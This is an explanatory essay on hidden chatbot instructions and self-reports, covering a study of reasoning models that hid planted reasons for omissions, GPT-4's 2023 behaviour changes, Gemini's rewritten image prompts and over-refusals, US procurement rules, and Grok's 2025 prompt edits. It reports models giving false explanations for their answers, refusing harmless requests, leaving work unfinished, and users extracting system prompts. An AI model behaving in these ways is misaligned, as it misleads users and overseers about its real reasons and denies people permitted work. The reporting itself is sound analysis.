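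A model may give a different cause for its answer even when the real one is available to it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using three models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each of their 50 requests asked for a list in which one item almost always appeared, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

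The researchers then planted a reason to leave that item out at the start of the model's reasoning. Some reasons were hostile, such as avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans, and others were mild, such as avoiding him because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. They ran each request 100 times per model with no planted reason, 100 times with a hostile one and 100 times with a mild one, for 45,000 answers in total. They then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item, and used another language model to judge whether the reply gave the planted reason as the cause.

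| Model | Item listed, nothing planted | Item listed, hostile reason planted | Item listed, mild reason planted | Hostile reason admitted | Mild reason admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted reasons clearly changed the answers, but the models seldom admitted to the hostile reasons. Instead they gave respectable explanations, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Results were much more mixed for the mild reasons, which Qwen3-235B admitted in most cases.

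These rates are probably somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues counted a reply as an admission only if it gave the planted reason as the model's own. They also appear to have included runs in which the model had listed the item after all and so had nothing to admit. Excluding those runs could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for mild reasons to as much as 63%, but its rate for hostile reasons would still be no more than 7%.

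Hao and colleagues describe the false explanations as concealment. They cite activity inside Qwen3-8B, the smallest of their three models, which partly matched patterns associated with flattery and dishonesty during these replies. The highest correlation among 50 items was 0.56, which is weak evidence of anything like an intention to hide the truth. The distinction matters little to a user, who gets a false explanation either way.

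A planted thought also differs from a hidden instruction. In a small case study, the researchers moved the text out of the model's reasoning. When they put it in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user's request. When they put it in the system prompt, the model referred to it as something in the assistant's reasoning, not as its own decision. Models may therefore be better at identifying an instruction they can read than a reason that looks like their own thought. But in tests described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used hints about the answer that researchers had planted in the prompt, and mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

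People also have difficulty explaining their own behaviour. The survey cites experiments that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. A fluent explanation from a person is also weak evidence, although the person does remember making the choice.

Models have some knowledge of themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) summarises research which found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour can do so better than another model can, and that models can sometimes describe an unstated rule they picked up in training. A chatbot might therefore correctly describe a trained habit that no prompt mentions. But this self-knowledge is patchy. In another study the survey covers, models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, matched their own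 internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

Other researchers change a model's internal activity directly, for instance by adding the pattern that represents a concept, and test whether the model detects the change. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which large models did. But a model might only be detecting something odd in its own earlier output. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore kept the visible text the same while changing the internal activity, and found that the model's reports still depended on the change.

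Researchers disagree about how much a model learns from this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the reports show only that a model can tell something is unusual, not that it is monitoring its internal states. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found even less. Its experimenters planted a state resembling pain in a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and they could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state more often than in comparison runs in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

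None of these abilities would have helped Grok's users find out why X had suspended Grok's account, because even a perfect report of the model's internal states would not have included the reason.

### How to check a recited text

A recited text is easier to check than an explanation because someone can compare the words with another copy. Asking again is also a useful test, since invented passages usually change from one answer to the next. Even with randomness turned off, the answers about Richard Feynman eventually diverged. A long text that comes back almost word for word ten times is therefore probably something the model can read or has memorised. Grok's reasons for its suspension would have failed this test immediately.

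Repetition does not establish where the text came from, as Weiss's discovery shows, or whether it is current. Newspapers and websites have reproduced Sydney's rules since 2023, so a later model could memorise them from those pages and recite them without having been given them as instructions.

The evidence is stronger if a second person recovers the same text without first showing it to the model. Someone who pastes in a leaked prompt and asks whether it is genuine learns very little from a yes. A chatbot with web search can also find the first person's post and repeat it. That risk was lower when von Hagen confirmed Sydney's rules a day after Liu obtained them, because there were few copies to find, but it grows quickly once a leak is famous.

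Published text or a product's code provides an independent check on what the model recites. A match is most convincing when the model recited the words before anyone published them, as Claude did with the sentences about Anthropic's peculiar position. Small differences may come from later editing, so a match is better evidence for the document as a whole than for any particular phrase.

Confirmation by the company can settle what the other checks leave open. Askell confirmed that Claude's document was real and that Anthropic had used it in training. Microsoft confirmed the rules and the codename, but not the cause of the hostile conversations.

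Confirmation has to come from a person who speaks for the company, which is easy to overlook when the chatbot has an official account. In August 2026 Grok sent some users long passages of meaningless words. Сизов (2026) writes in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, a Ukrainian news report, that xAI did not answer a request for comment. But Grok's account on X told users the problem was a rare, temporary glitch, while citing a status page that showed no incidents. In France, Begeek's *Grok déraille chez certains utilisateurs et génère du charabia* (2026) attributed almost the same description to xAI, probably based on the chatbot's reply.

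## GPT-4 in 2023: the claims that it had become worse and was lazy in winter

Users who distrust a chatbot's account of itself can measure its answers instead. People did this twice in 2023 with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. OpenAI's API let programmers send requests to the model from their own software, so they could repeat a question hundreds of times. In summer, researchers compared two versions of GPT-4 amid complaints that it was getting worse. In December, a user tested whether the date in GPT-4's hidden prompt made it lazy.

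### The summer complaints

By July, many enthusiasts had believed for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) reports that a widely viewed post claimed OpenAI had weakened the model to save computing time and money, an accusation developers later made against Anthropic. OpenAI denied weakening GPT-4, and the believers took the denial as gaslighting. In June, an OpenAI employee had said that models in the API did not change without notice. Willison (2023) pointed out that this statement did not cover ChatGPT, which he suspected OpenAI updated much more often.

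Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI offered through the API. They did the same for GPT-3.5, an older model. They left the system prompt at its default and turned the randomness almost off. The revised version of their paper, from October, covers eight tasks:

| Task and measure | Questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
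|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (correct) | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, a digit puzzle (correct) | 500 | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (answered directly) | 100 | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Opinion survey (answered) | 1,506 | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Questions that need several facts (correct) | 7,405 | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
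| Programming (code runs as given and passes tests) | 50 | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| US medical exam (correct) | 340 | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles (correct) | 467 | 24.6% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

GPT-4 clearly changed, but not always for the worse. It got much better at questions that need several facts. Its lower score on sensitive questions, such as how to make money while breaking the law, was arguably an improvement too.

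### What the prime numbers showed

The result that made headlines came from the first version of the paper, which tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 identified 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, even if it could not recognise primes.

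Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. They chose numbers with no prime factor below 30, so that the last digit would not give away the answer. The March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. In most cases neither version did the calculation. The March version would list the divisors it had to check, then say the number was prime without dividing by any of them.

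On this evidence, GPT-4 had switched from one guess to another. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt) and its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Capabilities come from the first stage of training, which is too expensive to repeat, but companies regularly redo post-training, which can bring out or suppress a capability. They concluded that the study showed a change in behaviour and no loss of capability.

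The revised paper added 500 composite numbers to the test. Its figures imply that GPT-4 correctly classified about 97.6% of the primes and 70.4% of the composites in March, and about 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites in June. The June version got about half the answers right only because half the numbers were composite.

The March version seems to have done better here than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, but the new composites were easier. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew them at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit. Someone who rejected those and called every other number prime would score about 84% overall, the same as GPT-4 in March. This does not prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut. When the researchers read eight of its March answers closely, they found mostly sound reasoning with some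 arithmetic errors.

Users still had good reason to complain. The researchers had told the model to think step by step, but the June version answered without doing so. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four, about the length of "[No]". In March the instruction had raised GPT-4's score from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made almost no difference. Anyone whose prompts relied on it would have found GPT-4 less useful, regardless of its underlying ability. A similar change in behaviour explains at least part of the fall in the programming score. The June version added text around its code that stopped the code from running as given.

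ChatGPT's hidden instructions cannot explain these differences, because the researchers did not use ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that month that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", as quoted in Scientific American. Zaharia confirmed that he and his colleagues were not alleging that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse.

The study also does not establish what the people complaining had noticed. Willison thought it more likely that they were seeing more of GPT-4's flaws now that the novelty had worn off. He also said that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story". Release notes would at least have let users check whether a decline they noticed coincided with an update.

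### The winter-break theory

In late November 2023, users began to complain that ChatGPT was leaving work unfinished. In *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*, Jeffrey describes a user who asked ChatGPT to fill in a data file with many entries. ChatGPT filled in one entry and told him to use it as a template for the rest.

On December 8 OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X that "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". It added that model behaviour could be unpredictable. In a later statement, quoted by The Daily Beast, the company said it did not mean the model had changed itself. It said that perhaps only some prompts gave worse results, and that customers and staff could take a long time to notice such patterns.

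If the model was the same, perhaps its input had changed. ChatGPT's hidden system prompt included the current date, so at least that part of the input was different. Replying to OpenAI's post, one user wondered whether language models "get seasonal depression", since they imitate people and most people live in the northern hemisphere. In the winter-break theory that developed from this, the model had learned from human writing that people slow down in December, so it did less when its prompt gave a December date.

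Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt according to CIO Dive, tested the theory through the API. He repeatedly gave GPT-4 Turbo, then the newest version, the same programming task, with a system prompt that set the month as either May or December. The 477 answers he collected for each month averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. He calculated that if the date had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in four million attempts.

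Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that Lynch had used the wrong statistical test for this kind of data. Van der Watt (2023) reported in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that Arawjo ran a more suitable test and found no significant difference. But TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* mentions a report of a successful reproduction.

### How many answers a test needs

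Conflicting results are normal when the groups are small. How many answers a tester needs depends on the difference they hope to detect and on the standard deviation, which measures how widely the lengths spread around their average. A common rule puts the number in each group at about

16 ÷ (difference ÷ standard deviation)²

A tester can estimate how many answers to collect for each month by dividing the difference in average length by the standard deviation, squaring the result, and dividing 16 by that square. With that many answers, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual threshold, which gives a false alarm in one test in 20 when there is no real difference. Suppose December answers are 200 characters shorter on average and the standard deviation is 800. The difference is a quarter of the standard deviation, a quarter squared is a sixteenth,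 and 16 divided by a sixteenth is 256, so the tester needs 256 answers for each month. To detect a difference of 100 characters, they would need 1,024 for each month.

Lynch's published figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 630 characters. With that much variation, he needed about 140 answers per month to detect the effect reliably, and he had more than three times as many. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a failed replication, by someone it does not name, with only 80 answers per month. Even if Lynch's figures were exactly right, a test that small would have had little more than an even chance of detecting the effect, so its failure is weak evidence against his finding.

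Arawjo's objection concerned the distribution of the answers' lengths. Many statistical tests work best when values spread evenly around the average, but a few answers may be far longer than the rest. If nine answers have 4,000 characters each, a tenth with 14,000 raises the average to 5,000. In a small sample, one or two such answers can create or hide a difference between months. Some tests avoid this by ranking all the answers by length and checking whether one month's tend to rank higher, so only an extreme answer's rank matters, not how long it is. With 477 answers in each group, however, averages are fairly stable unless the lengths are extremely lopsided, so skew alone probably does not explain Lynch's result.

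Repeated testing creates false alarms too. Twelve months make 66 possible pairs, and if the date had no effect at all, about three would still pass the usual threshold by chance. Similarly, if 20 people each run one test, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a false alarm, and that person has the most interesting result to post. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Lynch's result would easily pass the threshold corrected for 66 tests, but a replication that only just passed the usual threshold would not.

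The main weakness of Lynch's test is that he used only one task and two dates. His 477 answers per month are good evidence about that task, but not about others. *Can We Count on LLMs?* found that trivial changes of wording could shift GPT-4's accuracy on simple calculations by far more than chance would explain. Changing "May" to "December" is also a change of wording, so to blame winter, a tester would need to try many tasks in all twelve months and find that answers were consistently shorter in the winter months.

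### Later tests of the date

Two studies from 2026 came closer to this, though with newer models. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six models the same questions under nine dates between 2024 and 2026, with randomness off. From one date to another, typically 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong, but overall scores barely moved because the changes largely cancelled out. Answer length changed by between 5% and 27% on average, depending on the model. Lynch's 5% gap on a single task could therefore come from changing the date at all, regardless of season.

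*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024. On multiple-choice questions, a model's best and worst dates differed by up to six percentage points, but no date or part of the year was consistently better. If models had learned from people to slack off in December, their scores should have tended to dip together. Instead, any two models were on the same side of their yearly averages on 51% of dates, about what chance would produce.

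These results make a general December slump unlikely, but neither study tested GPT-4 Turbo, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured accuracy, not how much the models wrote. ChatGPT's prompt included the date, which can affect a model's answers, but nobody has established that it made ChatGPT lazy.

### Other explanations for the laziness

Even if Lynch's effect was real, it could hardly explain the complaints. Arawjo pointed out that the difference was too small for users to notice, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*. The complaints also included a file with only one entry filled in, which is quite different from an answer that is 5% shorter.

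*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, from the makers of the programming tool Aider, measured unfinished work on 89 tasks likely to elicit comments such as "add logic here" in place of code. GPT-4 Turbo scored 20%, and the June version of GPT-4 scored 26%. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to present its edits in a different format raised its score to 61%.

Users tried their own fixes. One told OpenAI that he got complete answers by claiming to have no fingers. Aider tested a similar prompt, which said that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000, but it made the scores worse.

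The simplest explanation for the complaints may be that users were getting used to a model that OpenAI had updated in November. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, attributes to OpenAI's chief executive a December post in which the company said that separate training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different writing styles and refusals. Aider's scores support this explanation only slightly, since the two versions differ by about five tasks out of 89.

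In January 2024 OpenAI released another version of GPT-4 Turbo. The announcement, *New embedding models and API updates*, describes it as "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'" but gives no cause. A post on the forum of Cursor, another programming tool, reported that the new version did worse on Aider's test. Altman wrote in February that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy". By May, when the theory predicted that ChatGPT would recover, OpenAI had already changed it, so an improvement would not have shown that the season was responsible.

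The winter-break theory treated the supposed slowdown as an accident of training. A date is useful in a prompt for ordinary reasons, such as working out what "next Tuesday" means. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported a rival idea, that OpenAI had a motive because a lazier chatbot saves it money. Shorter answers do cost less to produce, which gives the company a reason to welcome them but doesn't show that it intended them. The only direct evidence about its intentions was its own statement that the laziness was not deliberate.

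## Gemini's altered historical images in 2024 and the US rule that followed

In early February 2024, Google let its chatbot Gemini generate images, including images of people. Within three weeks, Gemini had produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Google had stopped it from generating images of people. Many users suspected that Google was secretly adding words about diversity to their requests. They had better evidence than the users who thought ChatGPT had become lazy because it was winter. A US executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy later used images like these as an example.

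### What users saw and what they inferred

Gemini changed the race or sex of people from history, and it apparently refused to draw white people, as Gizmodo (2024) reported. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes Gemini refusing a request for a picture of a white family. Gemini cited its guidelines and said it could not make images that "specify ethnicity or race", but it drew a Black family when asked. A rule against specifying race would have blocked both pictures, so the reply did not accurately describe whatever caused the refusal.

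Gemini gave users a better clue when someone asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. It declined but offered a written description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", according to the internet-culture site Know Your Meme. The user had not mentioned any. One explanation is that Google's software had added those words to the request and the model treated them as the user's. This reply is more convincing than an answer to a leading question because nobody had asked Gemini about its instructions, but a chatbot can also misstate a request even when nothing has been added to it.

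Other users got Gemini to produce text about its own prompts. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, had shared a way to do this on LinkedIn two weeks earlier. He observed that Google's modified prompts mentioned different ethnicities. At that point there was little public discussion of this for Gemini to repeat. A news article on the AI Incident Database mentions someone on X who also claimed to have got Gemini to describe the system, but it concludes only that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before passing a request to the image generator.

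OpenAI had already announced a similar technique for its own image generator, DALL-E, in July 2022. It applied the technique when a request described a person, such as a "firefighter", without specifying race or gender. Such a rule could produce inaccurate historical images. A request for a German soldier in 1943 does not specify race either, but the date and country allow much less variety than "firefighter" does.

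### What Google confirmed

Google paused the feature on February 22 (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*). The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want players of only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

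Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could mean further training, a written instruction or both. He did not mention rewritten prompts or a hidden instruction. In its heading, a news report carried by Michigan Public (2024) attributed the problem to a "fine-tuning" error. Fine-tuning normally means further training, so the heading was more specific than Google had been.

Journalists were more definite that Gemini rewrote users' requests. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains that Gemini interpreted each request and sent its own version to Imagen 2, a separate model that made the images.

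Pirate Wires' *Google's Culture of Fear*, a highly critical article that cites unnamed people close to the project, gives the most detailed account. It reports that when Gemini recognised a request for a picture, it passed the request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite such requests in line with Google's diversity rules. Google had trained this smaller model on examples that a third model wrote from a several-page "preamble" on diversity.

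If this is accurate, the preamble did not need to be present when a user asked for an image of a Viking, because the smaller model would already have learned to rewrite requests as the preamble specified, much as Claude learned from its constitution. Users who suspected an instruction would have been right about the source of the behaviour, but they might not have found the full text in Gemini's system prompt.

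### How much of the theory was right

Google very probably rewrote prompts. The evidence includes the text the chatbot recited to Gostev, the reply about Fairchild and the accounts of Pirate Wires' informants, and OpenAI had already used a similar method. But Google's explanation does not confirm the rewriting, and the supposed wording of the instructions comes from a chatbot's recitations. These can be invented or inexact even when a real text exists.

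The claim about what caused the altered images is well supported, because Google acknowledged that its own effort to show a range of people had produced them. If that effort worked by adding words, the effect was also direct, since an image generator given the words "South Asian" will usually draw a South Asian person. Raghavan's post included no ablation that would settle this.

Adding ethnicities to a request does not make a model reject it, so the refusals need another explanation. Google attributed them to excessive caution. Raghavan wrote that this caution had developed "over time" but did not say how. Google had presumably retrained the model or changed another part of the system. Casey Newton judged in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* that the refusal to depict white people was more likely a bug than a policy.

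People disagreed most about the motive. Some saw a clumsy correction for biased data. Image generators learn from pictures that underrepresent many groups, and Brookings (2024) noted that they tend to reproduce stereotypes and that recent attempts to fix this had backfired. Gostev thought Google had overcompensated for such a bias, and Newton gave the same reason for rewriting prompts. Newton also gave a commercial reason. He said a chatbot has no information about who is using it, so offering several kinds of people makes the first picture more likely to satisfy the user.

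Others gave political explanations. In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), former employees said the failure came from a culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of excellence. Stratechery accused Google of timidity and argued that technology companies had long been sensitive to accusations of bias. Pirate Wires' sources claimed that the team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch.

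These accounts are compatible up to a point. Correcting for biased data involves a judgement about whom pictures ought to show, and Google openly defended that judgement on X, writing that a wide range of people was "generally a good thing". The accounts disagree over whether Google wanted false pictures of history. Raghavan denied it, and chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that the biased responses were "completely unacceptable". Both had an interest in saying so, but the critics' evidence does not contradict them. A warning before launch would show that Google accepted a known risk, and a culture in which staff feared to object could explain why nobody stopped the launch, but neither would show that anyone wanted pictures of Black Nazi soldiers.

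### The executive order of July 2025

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Without naming Gemini, it describes a major AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings "because it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". It then describes a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of people of other races.

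If the first example refers to Gemini, the order went further than Google's explanation. Google had said that it tuned the tool to show a variety of people and overlooked cases where variety was wrong, while the order described a choice to put DEI above accuracy. The order also attributed the problem to training, whereas many users had blamed text that Google added to their requests.

The order tells agencies to buy only large language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful when users want facts, and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A vendor can therefore break the first principle by accident, but breaking the second depends partly on intent, which is the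 hardest of the three claims to prove. A line that added ethnicities to every request might violate the neutrality principle if it were secret, but arguably not if it were displayed to users.

The order also required the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write guidance for agencies. The guidance had to let vendors show they were open about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. It also had to avoid, where practicable, making vendors reveal model weights. If an agency cancels a contract because a vendor broke the principles and failed to correct the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

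### What vendors must disclose

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance in December 2025 as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Whenever agencies seek offers for a language model, they must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product
- a model, system or data card, meaning a summary of matters such as training, known risks and test scores
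- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an inbox

System prompts are in a second, optional tier rather than on this list. If an agency decides it needs more information because of how it plans to use a model, it may ask for the system-level prompts that guide the model's answers, particularly where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It may also ask about training that affects accuracy, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of bias tests. If the vendor is reselling another company's model, the agency may ask what the vendor has added, including its own system prompts.

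The government therefore sees a system prompt only if an agency asks for it and the vendor can supply it. Vought acknowledges in his memo that a reseller may need the developer's cooperation to do so. The memo does not require agencies to publish what they receive, so users of a government chatbot may learn nothing more about its instructions.

The memo applies least firmly to image generators. For tools that make pictures or voices, agencies are required to use the guidance to set documentation requirements only "where practicable". Gemini's separate rewriting model, if it existed as Pirate Wires described, would probably count as a language model, but an agency would have no specific reason under the rules to ask about it.

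The memo also exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow the guidance for those systems too. Agencies should amend existing contracts as far as practicable, at the latest before extending them. The memo expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

### What happened in 2026

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and their rules differed noticeably. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff in May, turned part of OMB's optional tier into a standard contract clause. If the government asks, a contractor must provide enough information to describe the "system prompts and safety policies that materially affect model behavior", though the clause does not explicitly require the full text. The contractor must also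 give advance notice of certain changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation, but that list does not name system prompts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, took the opposite approach. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), repeated the order's neutrality wording, including the reference to DEI. It required documents on request about a system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", and let the government run its own tests on the system as configured for government users.

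Vendors objected to a revised draft in June. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' coalition as saying that companies which merely pass on someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of those models' behaviour.

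The final version of GSA's AI contract clause took effect on October 19. It dropped the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build and configure a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. They must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. The government kept its right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". According to the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, formal rulemaking will follow.

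Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, greeted the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah". She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request.

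The day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon told its purchasing officials that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that let each part of the department choose transparency requirements to suit the purchase. Officials may therefore see the system prompt under some contracts but not others.

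### Whether to inspect instructions or answers

There are good practical reasons to read system prompts. Neumann and colleagues point out that people without technical training could scrutinise them because they are in ordinary language, whereas other ways of giving a model values are opaque to non-experts. An official can read a prompt in an afternoon, and a company can correct a bad line immediately. Prompts are also useful evidence under a principle that forbids intentional bias. If Google had kept a line in Gemini's prompt that added ethnicities to every picture, a reader might well have foreseen the problem with pictures of Vikings before the public noticed it.

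The same ease of editing weakens the inspection, because a company can rewrite a prompt after an official has approved it. GSA's seven-day notice requirement partly addresses this by covering any change that materially increases bias. But it relies on the contractor to detect the increase, and Neumann and colleagues found that developers rarely report systematic tests of what their prompts do.

A more serious objection is that a model can acquire a slant in training and keep it under a neutral prompt. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that bias is inherent in the data and design of all AI systems, and that a model trained mostly on polarised sources will give polarised answers. She objects that OMB's memo does not cover where the training data came from. The order's own example supports her, because it describes a model that "was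 trained" to alter historical figures. Similarly, if an official ordered Northline to delete the line about refunds from its chatbot's prompt, the chatbot would still avoid explaining them almost as often.

Testing the answers can detect a slant from either source. OMB's memo and the Energy Department's clause both mention prompt pairs, two requests that differ in one respect, such as the political party they name. The requests for a white family and a Black family were an informal version of this test, and they exposed unequal treatment even though nobody outside Google knew the cause. A proper test would use many pairs and repeat each one. If it found a slant, rerunning it with the hidden instructions removed could show whether the company needed to edit them or retrain its model.

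Hickok is also concerned that OMB's memo lets agencies rely on test results from vendors, who benefit from good scores and can train their models to do well on familiar tests. In March she also noted that the administration was expanding its use of Grok, even though her organisation and others had warned OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral. GSA has the right to run its own tests, which would make agencies less dependent on vendors if officials use that right.

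They would still have to decide which differences count as bias. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". The Pentagon faces a similar difficulty. In a memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objective answers. In the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Mark Dalton asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets.

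## Grok in 2025: edited instructions and suspicions about the owner

A rule against intentional bias requires evidence of intent, which outsiders seldom have. Grok's users had more of it than most outsiders, because its owner, Elon Musk, often complained in public about its answers. Musk controlled both xAI and X, where users had been asking Grok to settle their arguments, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes. When Grok's answers changed in 2025, many people suspected a motive before they had seen any instruction. They suspected an instruction in four episodes that year. In February and May, it turned out to exist. In early July they probably blamed the wrong line, and days later they suspected an instruction that nobody could find.

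### February: sources on Musk and Trump

Within days of Grok 3's release in February 2025, users posted answers in which it named Donald Trump as deserving the death penalty, and others in which it called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI fixed the first problem by adding a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases. Users then found another line, which instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

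Users found the instruction about sources by asking Grok for it. Euronews (2025) describes an archived conversation in which a user asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to share its instructions. The reply included the line about sources and a disclaimer that Grok lacked the data for a definitive answer, but it still called Musk "a notable contender". To many users, the instruction looked like censorship on the owner's behalf.

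Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and chief engineer, soon confirmed that the line was real. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that "Elon was not involved at any point". xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

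The claim that the line existed was therefore true, but the line's effect is less certain. After the removal, Euronews found that Grok named Musk without hedging. Nolan, who put the same questions to Grok at about that time, got a milder answer, that Musk amplified disinformation but was "not the top dog in some grand disinformation scheme". These are single answers, and Grok had named Musk even with the line in place. The instruction to ignore the most critical sources probably made Grok more cautious, but nobody published repeated answers with and without it.

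By April 13, Grok was giving cautious answers again. When The Decoder asked who spread the most misinformation on X, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 replied that it was difficult to say, even when the reporter rephrased the question. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI said that it had not changed the prompt, which suggests that the company may have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way. Different search results could also explain the change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about such controls.

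There is little evidence about motive. The line served Musk's interests, but an employee could have added it without an order, guessing that Musk would like it. Babuschkin's denial is the only direct testimony, and he worked for Musk. He also presented the affair as a success for openness, because users had been able to read the prompt. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this instruction was only meant to stop Grok from including the prompt in answers by accident.

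### May: "white genocide" in unrelated answers

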